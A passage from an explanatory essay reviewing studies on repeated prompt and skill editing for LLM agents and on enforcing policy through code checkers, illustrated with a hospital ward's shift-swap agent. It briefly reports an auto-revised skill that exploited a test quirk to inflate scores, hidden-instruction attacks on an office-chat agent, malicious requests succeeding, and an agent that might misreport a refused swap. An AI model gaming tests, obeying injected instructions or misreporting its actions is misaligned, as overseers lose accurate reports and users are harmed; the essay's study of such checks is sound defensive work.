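Late rounds of editing still produced improvements. Liu and colleagues chose the best version for each combination of model and task type, and six of the 11 edited skills they chose came from rounds 6 to 9. One run with GPT-5.5 on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, improved in round 1, produced seven versions that were no better, then improved again in round 9. A team that stops after a few fruitless rounds may therefore miss a useful edit.

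The next table shows scores on held-out test tasks, which were not used to make the repairs or choose the version. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved with the original skill, the percentage solved with the chosen version, and the round that version came from.

| Task type | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 75.6 → 77.9 (round 9) | 76.9 → 76.6 (round 1) | 73.0 → 73.9 (round 1) |
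| Questions on government documents | 62.8 → 69.6 (round 9) | No better version | No better version |
| Spreadsheet editing | 50.2 → 85.8 (round 6) | 42.0 → 79.7 (round 7) | 39.9 → 68.7 (round 3) |
| Research mathematics | 49.1 → 42.5 (round 3) | 41.5 → 64.2 (round 9) | 10.4 → 20.8 (round 8) |
| Questions on page images | No better version | 95.5 → 96.0 (round 4) | Not tested |

The spreadsheet gains are far too large to be luck. Formulas written as text left cells empty, so the tasks required a step that the original skill lacked. One successful revision added instructions to write the values, reopen the file and check it. As in the Skill study of maintainers' rules, the biggest gains seem to have come from supplying missing information.

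Several smaller changes may be noise, because scores also varied when Liu and colleagues reran some unedited skills. On the mathematics tasks, the same file scored 49.1%, 43.4% and 40.6% with GPT-5.5, so the apparent fall to 42.5% is within the range of these reruns. With DeepSeek, an unedited file scored 10.4% once and 23.6% another time, so the apparent rise to 20.8% could also be chance. In another case, eight validation runs of one unchanged skill gave scores from 71% to 84%, so luck can account for much of the best score from ten runs.

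None of the chosen skills solved all the test tasks. Even the best spreadsheet skill failed on 14%, and the four versions after it scored lower on the validation set. The loops levelled off or reached the ten-round limit, but no run showed that the covered failures had stopped.

### Repairs that don't carry over

A repaired prompt may pass the cases that led to the repairs and still fail on new ones. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested six ways of writing skills, five of which revised them for up to 20 rounds. Of the 36 final skills, 21 did better on the training tasks than an agent without a skill. On new tasks of the same type, five of the 21 kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

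In one run, for example, an edit in round 2 added general checks on files and their contents, which raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. In round 9, a rule to create a summary file when required was changed to always create one. The training score rose by 5 points, but the test score fell by 5. The test sets had only 17 and 23 tasks, so each change in test score amounts to only a few tasks, but the second rule would likely cause trouble on tasks that don't require a summary file.

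Reading the edits wouldn't have identified the bad one. A language model given the text of both edits predicted that each would do harm. Across 45 edits, its predictions correlated at 0.39 with the real effect on spreadsheet tasks and at about zero with the effect on biomedical ones. The ward's manager might predict the effects better, but she should still run the tests.

Piao and colleagues also built a method that keeps an edit only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks. In the idealised count, this keeps r below 0.5, so 20 failures would need fewer than 40 repairs. The limit applies only to failures that the validation tasks can detect. The method had the best test score on all six sets of tasks, but it also writes a new skill for each task and may retry once, so the acceptance rule may not explain the scores.

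Learning from failures alone can be much less effective. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks they had failed three times in a row. The agents revised their stored notes, skills or guidance after each failure, without being told that they had failed or why. They could then solve some of the original tasks, but their scores on held-out tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Extending the loop to 800 tasks in a text-based house, such as finding and moving objects, didn't change this.

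When the researchers checked the revisions by hand, they found that between 25% and 53% were based on a wrong diagnosis, depending on the model and the tasks. Even with only the correct lessons, held-out scores in four of five tests were no better than with no lessons. Many of the lessons were too specific to the task that had produced them.

The study by Liu and colleagues suggests instead that failures are useful to learn from, since all 11 of the edited skills they chose came from runs that included failures rather than runs that showed only successes. But their editing model's input showed which attempts had failed and often how the output differed from the correct one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, revealing the official verdicts helped only a little, and learning from successes helped more. The agent had also failed every time on the tasks in that experiment, so better instructions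 may not have been enough to fix them. The ward is in a better position, because Ben's complaint identified exactly what had gone wrong.

A score can also improve without the behaviour people wanted. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), an automatically revised skill included the fact that one answer option in a mathematics test was correct whenever it appeared. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with that option, but fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. The overall score rose by about 20 points because of this quirk of the test.

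### Loops that kept improving

Some loops improve for several rounds and then hold their gains. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) revised skills for an agent that operates apps through their screens. The agent's success rate went from 56.2% to 61.9%, 68.6%, 68.6% and 69.5% over five rounds. In Piao and colleagues' 20-round runs on software repair and health questions, test scores rose along with training scores. On the health questions, every method beat the agent without a skill, even though the test questions came from medical specialties absent from the training questions.

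Later edits don't necessarily undo earlier ones either. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught agents one kind of trading task, updated them three times on unrelated kinds, and then retested them on the first. With eight of the nine methods of storing experience, the agents' scores fell less on average than those of an agent that stored nothing. The exception was SkillOpt, which revises a skill document. Where losses occurred, a minority of runs accounted for most of them. But when the researchers reversed a relationship the agents had already learned, no method adapted reliably.

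Whether repeated editing helps seems to depend on both the feedback and the way the edits are made. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), a model rewrote skills for 30 rounds without feedback, and the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 75.3% to 63.2%. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) warns that repeatedly rewriting a whole set of instructions can shorten it until useful details disappear and performance drops sharply. Its method instead adds to and reorganises the instructions, which avoids that loss but lets the text grow.

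Some failures also persist through many edits. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) counted how many consecutive revisions each type of failure survived. The most persistent were mainly reasoning errors, such as faulty arithmetic or combining facts incorrectly, rather than formatting mistakes. In Chakrabarti's experiment, prompts still met only 44.0% of the hidden constraints after 51 rounds. If the ward's agent keeps miscalculating the hours between shifts, adding another sentence about rest to its prompt may not help.

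The ward could easily conclude too soon that its loop of fixes has ended. If it gets ten bad swap requests a year, a year without complaints might mean that the agent refused all ten, but ten correct refusals rule out only failure rates above 26%, with 95% confidence. If nobody checks the approved swaps, the agent may also have approved bad ones that no one complained about.

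## Moving a fix out of the prompt and into enforced code

The ward can stop its agent from completing bad swaps without making the language model more reliable. The agent still talks to the nurses and proposes changes, but it no longer writes to the roster directly. Its swap tool sends each proposal to a short program, the checker, which applies the ward's rules and either makes the change or rejects it.

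### One swap request

Suppose Ben repeats his April request. He has a Monday night shift and wants to trade his Wednesday early shift for Carla's Tuesday early shift.

1. The agent reads his message and calls the swap tool with the two names and the two shifts.
2. The checker loads the current roster and makes the swap in a copy.
3. For both nurses, it calculates x[i,t,night] + x[i,t+1,early] on every pair of days that the swap affects. For Ben on Monday and Tuesday, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, above the limit of 1.
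4. The checker leaves the real roster unchanged and returns a reason: "Refused: Ben would work Monday night and Tuesday early."
5. The agent explains this to Ben and can propose another swap, which has to pass the same check.

The checker also settles the case that the ward's sentence left unclear. When a nurse with a Tuesday early shift takes over a colleague's Monday night shift, the sum for the resulting roster is again 2.

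The checker has to process one swap at a time. Otherwise, one request could give Ben a Monday night shift and another a Tuesday early shift, and each would pass when checked against the old roster. The checker also needs the shifts from the last day of the previous month. The agent must have no other way to change the roster, such as a general database tool.

The ward already has most of the code. The program that checks finished rosters independently of the solver model can check swaps too.

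### Which guarantees return

| | Sentence in the prompt | Check in code |
|---|---|---|
| A swap that breaks the rule | Becomes less likely | Cannot take effect |
| Testing Ben's case | Takes many runs, scored as a rate | Takes one run, with the same answer every time |
| Adding another rule | Can weaken this one | Cannot let a refused swap through |
| Replacing the language model | Can change the rule's effect | Leaves the check as it was |
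| What the agent tells Ben | Can vary | Can vary |

With the checker in place, the ward could delete the sentence from its prompt. On the earlier invented figures, the agent would then attempt about seven bad swaps a year, the checker would refuse them all, and the number of harmless swaps refused or queried would fall from about 50 a year back to about 30.

The guarantee covers only the roster. The agent could still tell Ben that his refused swap had gone through, or it could turn down a harmless swap without calling the tool. The checker also enforces only the rule the ward wrote, so a late shift followed by an early one still passes.

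The checker can also give a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. The ward requires both nurses to agree to a swap. If the checker relies on the agent to report that Carla has agreed, a mistaken agent can get a swap approved without her agreement. It would be safer to send Carla a confirmation request and let the checker read her reply. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses confirmations that apply to one exact proposal and work only once. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a checker that takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

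### From policy documents to checks

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM automated much of the work of writing such checks. Before the agent goes into service, language models link each passage of an airline's policy to the tools it governs, then write Python code to check calls to those tools.

The researchers tested the checks on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. They used the 22 of 50 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. With the checks, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the chance of succeeding in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that chance only to 27.3%. The researchers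 left out the other 28 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how often faulty checks would block legitimate requests.

Other systems write the rules in more formal languages:

- Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translate the policy into logical constraints. Before each tool call, the solver Z3 looks for a contradiction between the call and the policy.
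- Sankar and colleagues write rules in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They proved that their checker's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules.
- Amazon's cloud division released a commercial service on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway outside the agent's code checks each tool call against rules in a language called Cedar.

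A Cedar policy is a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules that cover who may do what to which resource, and under what conditions (*AutoCedar*, 2026). Cedar keeps no record of earlier actions, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes as a limitation for agents. To use Cedar, the ward would need another program to look up the roster, check whether the swap creates a forbidden pair of shifts, and pass the result to Cedar.

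### Compliance and lost work

Three of these studies used τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The table compares agents that had the policy only in their prompt with agents whose tool calls also went through a checker.

| Study | Rule-breaking without and with checks | Task success without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues, airline | About half of changes invalid, then 29% | Similar, slightly higher with checks |
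| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66.3% of changes, then 2.6% | 39.2%, then 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | 30.8% of changes, then 6.9% | 52.4%, then 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues, three domains | At least 33 forbidden calls, then none | 72.7%, then 70.9% |

None of the differences in task success from Yu and colleagues or Sankar and colleagues is statistically significant. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, however, the chance of succeeding in all three attempts rose significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%.

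An agent can also break fewer rules by doing less. In Yu and colleagues' airline tests, the number of changes the agent made fell from 353 to 116, but most of the lost changes had broken rules. The number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, and in the retail tests it rose from 423 to 542. The same airline rules reduced a second model's compliant changes much more, from 54 to 26. Yet that model, Llama 3.3 70B, doubled its task success from 22.8% to 46.8%, presumably because many airline tasks require the agent to refuse.

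The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the policy. If a customer's "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline agent without checks broke the rules in 36.8% of its changes, not 66.3%.

τ²-bench may also flatter checkers, because its tools allow so much. The airline policy warns twice that the booking system doesn't check its own cancellation rules, as *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) concludes that checks help only if a program can decide the rule from the system's records, the tool would otherwise allow the action, and the agent meets such cases. A company whose booking system already refuses bad cancellations would gain less.

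Agents seem to do better when a checker explains why it refused a call. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, task success was 68.9% when the checker reported only that it had not executed the call, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. Four of the five models did better with the fuller message, but the largest did worse.

Strict rules can block most of an agent's useful work. When Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it, malicious requests succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Yu and colleagues tested an office-chat agent against instructions hidden in the text it read. After they broadened one rule so that the agent could act only on targets the user had named, it carried out none of the 105 attacks, down from 15. But its success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because many of those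 tasks involve people or channels that the agent has to look up.

High blocking rates can be misleading, because a checker that refused every change would score 100%. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical-records agent, and their Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. The study measured how much of the policy the rules covered, but not whether the agent could still do its job.

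### Errors in translation

A checker enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Winston and colleagues made four attempts at translating the airline policy:

1. A language model wrote the constraints directly, but they contained syntax errors and undefined terms.
2. The model corrected its work using Z3's error messages. The result ran but left out many essential rules.
3. An Amazon tool produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the policy, according to a language model that judged them. Many of the rules were too weak.
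4. The researchers gave the Amazon tool better instructions, then reviewed and corrected its output by hand.

The cancellation rule from the third attempt looked like a correct translation but failed because it allowed cancellation within 24 hours of booking without forbidding it otherwise. A human reader takes "you may cancel within 24 hours" to mean "only within 24 hours", but a solver applies that restriction only if it is written explicitly.

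Other errors make a rule too strict. In Yu and colleagues' retail translation, the rule "authenticate the user before any action" blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so no conversation could start. In a telecom test, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule instead forbade payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills that should get them.

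Yu and colleagues automatically check each rule for faults of the first kind, for example by making sure that it doesn't block the tool needed to satisfy it. These checks found faults in 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 retail ones. In a separate trial without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work. The checks cover only one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

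The reversed payment rule passed all the automatic checks. The researchers found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. The ward could replay last year's 1,000 swap requests in the same way. The checker should refuse about ten. If it refused 200, the ward would know something was wrong before any nurse was affected.

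A wrong rule can also escape detection because the test contains the same mistake. The airline policy forbids changing basic-economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. Yu and colleagues' checker refused such upgrades, and their handwritten test rules also counted the upgrades as violations. The researchers found the error only when they and another language model examined individual refusals.

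Even imperfect checks can help. In the IBM study, automatically generated checks passed an average of 75% of the tests a researcher had written by hand, yet agents using them did much better. *Soteria* (2026) reports that preparing the rules took a few hours per benchmark, although its researchers also had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results. Winston and colleagues found some of their errors by running the benchmark they later reported results on, so new requests would probably expose more.

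### Rules that need judgement

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, estimate that conventional code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, and that 95% of those need only simple checks. But they analysed only rules that were written out explicitly. Mondl and colleagues point out that one of the benchmarks, on medical records, had no safety policy, so Hong's team supplied one. Hong's team also reviewed 80 benchmarks and found that 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify. A workplace with vague rules would have to make them precise before it could put them in code.

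*PROBE* (2026) has 20 rules for a flight-booking agent, 16 of which have exact checks. The other four are hard to state exactly and initially needed a language model as judge. They cover mentioning premium options, suggesting a return flight, getting explicit confirmation and keeping internal prices private.

Sankar and colleagues' results show the same gap. With their checker in place, no forbidden call took effect, but a language model judge that read the full policy still flagged 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but some of the conversations it flagged presumably broke rules that nobody had formalised.

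A check on tool calls also can't make an agent act. As Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge, if the policy requires the agent to cancel a flight and it doesn't, there is no call to check. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses these omissions by turning the policy into a workflow and guiding the agent through the required steps. The chance of succeeding in all four attempts rose by an average of 20 percentage points, but this system relies on a language model, so it can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed check.

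A second language model can also approve or refuse each action. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in task success between this approach and their coded checks. But conversations took 74% longer, and when a smaller model did the checking, the agent succeeded in all five attempts at a task significantly less often. So the ward might use a model to check the tone of a reply, but it has no reason to use one to add up two shifts.

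### The case against more checks

Checks accumulate, like sentences in a prompt. If the ward turns some night shifts into on-call duty, its checker will reject harmless swaps until somebody updates it. The outdated check affects all of those requests, whereas an outdated sentence in the prompt might affect only some. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers whose agents run into too many restrictions may switch off the protection entirely.

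Old checks in code are easier to review than old sentences in a prompt, because the checker can record every refusal and the rule that caused it. The ward can also replay past requests with and without a rule to list which proposed swaps that rule blocked. A few rules may cause most of the refusals. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the rule requiring the user's confirmation accounted for 61% of airline refusals and 84% of retail ones.

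Stronger models may need fewer checks. In Hong and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better. If a model never attempts a forbidden action, checking for it only adds maintenance work.

A more capable model isn't always safer. In Sankar and colleagues' tests without a checker, malicious requests succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest Qwen model and 74.4% of the time against one about ten times its size. The largest and newest model did better, at 40.3%. The ward also can't tell from a low failure rate whether the next bad swap will get through. For a rule as simple as its ban on an early shift after a night shift, keeping the check is probably less work than proving that each new model doesn't need it.

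### Where a given fix belongs

Some systems already separate rules by type. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes one that uses "Intent Guards" to stop forbidden requests before the agent acts and "Playbooks" to give it step-by-step guidance. The ward can sort its own fixes with four questions:

1. **Can a program decide the case from records the agent can't alter?** If so, and the failure is an action, the fix belongs in code. To find out whether the rule is exact enough, two managers could separately mark 20 past requests as allowed or forbidden. If they disagree, they need to settle the rule before anyone programs it.
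2. **Does the fix involve choosing among many combinations?** Then it belongs in the solver model. A checker can refuse Ben's swap, but a solver can search the whole roster for a three-way trade that gives him the day off.
3. **Does the agent need a fact, a different tone or better judgement?** Then the fix belongs in the prompt, and a person should approve any decision where a mistake would be costly.
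4. **Does the same fault appear in unrelated tasks?** Then the cause is probably in the model's training, and the ward needs another model or, as a stopgap, a prompt edit.

| Failure | Where the fix belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent approves an early shift straight after a night | Code |
| The monthly roster gives one nurse every weekend | Solver model |
| The agent doesn't know when the night shift ends | Prompt |
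| The agent is curt with a nurse who has just lost a relative | Prompt |
| The agent gives in to anyone who insists, whatever the request | Training or another model, with code for the rules that must hold |

A rule can belong in more than one place. The ward needs its rest rule in the solver model for monthly rosters and in the checker for swaps. It might also keep a sentence about the rule in the prompt so that the agent doesn't offer nurses swaps that the checker will reject. Since the checker prevents the bad swaps, the ward can judge that sentence by whether it saves nurses time and whether it makes the agent turn down harmless requests.
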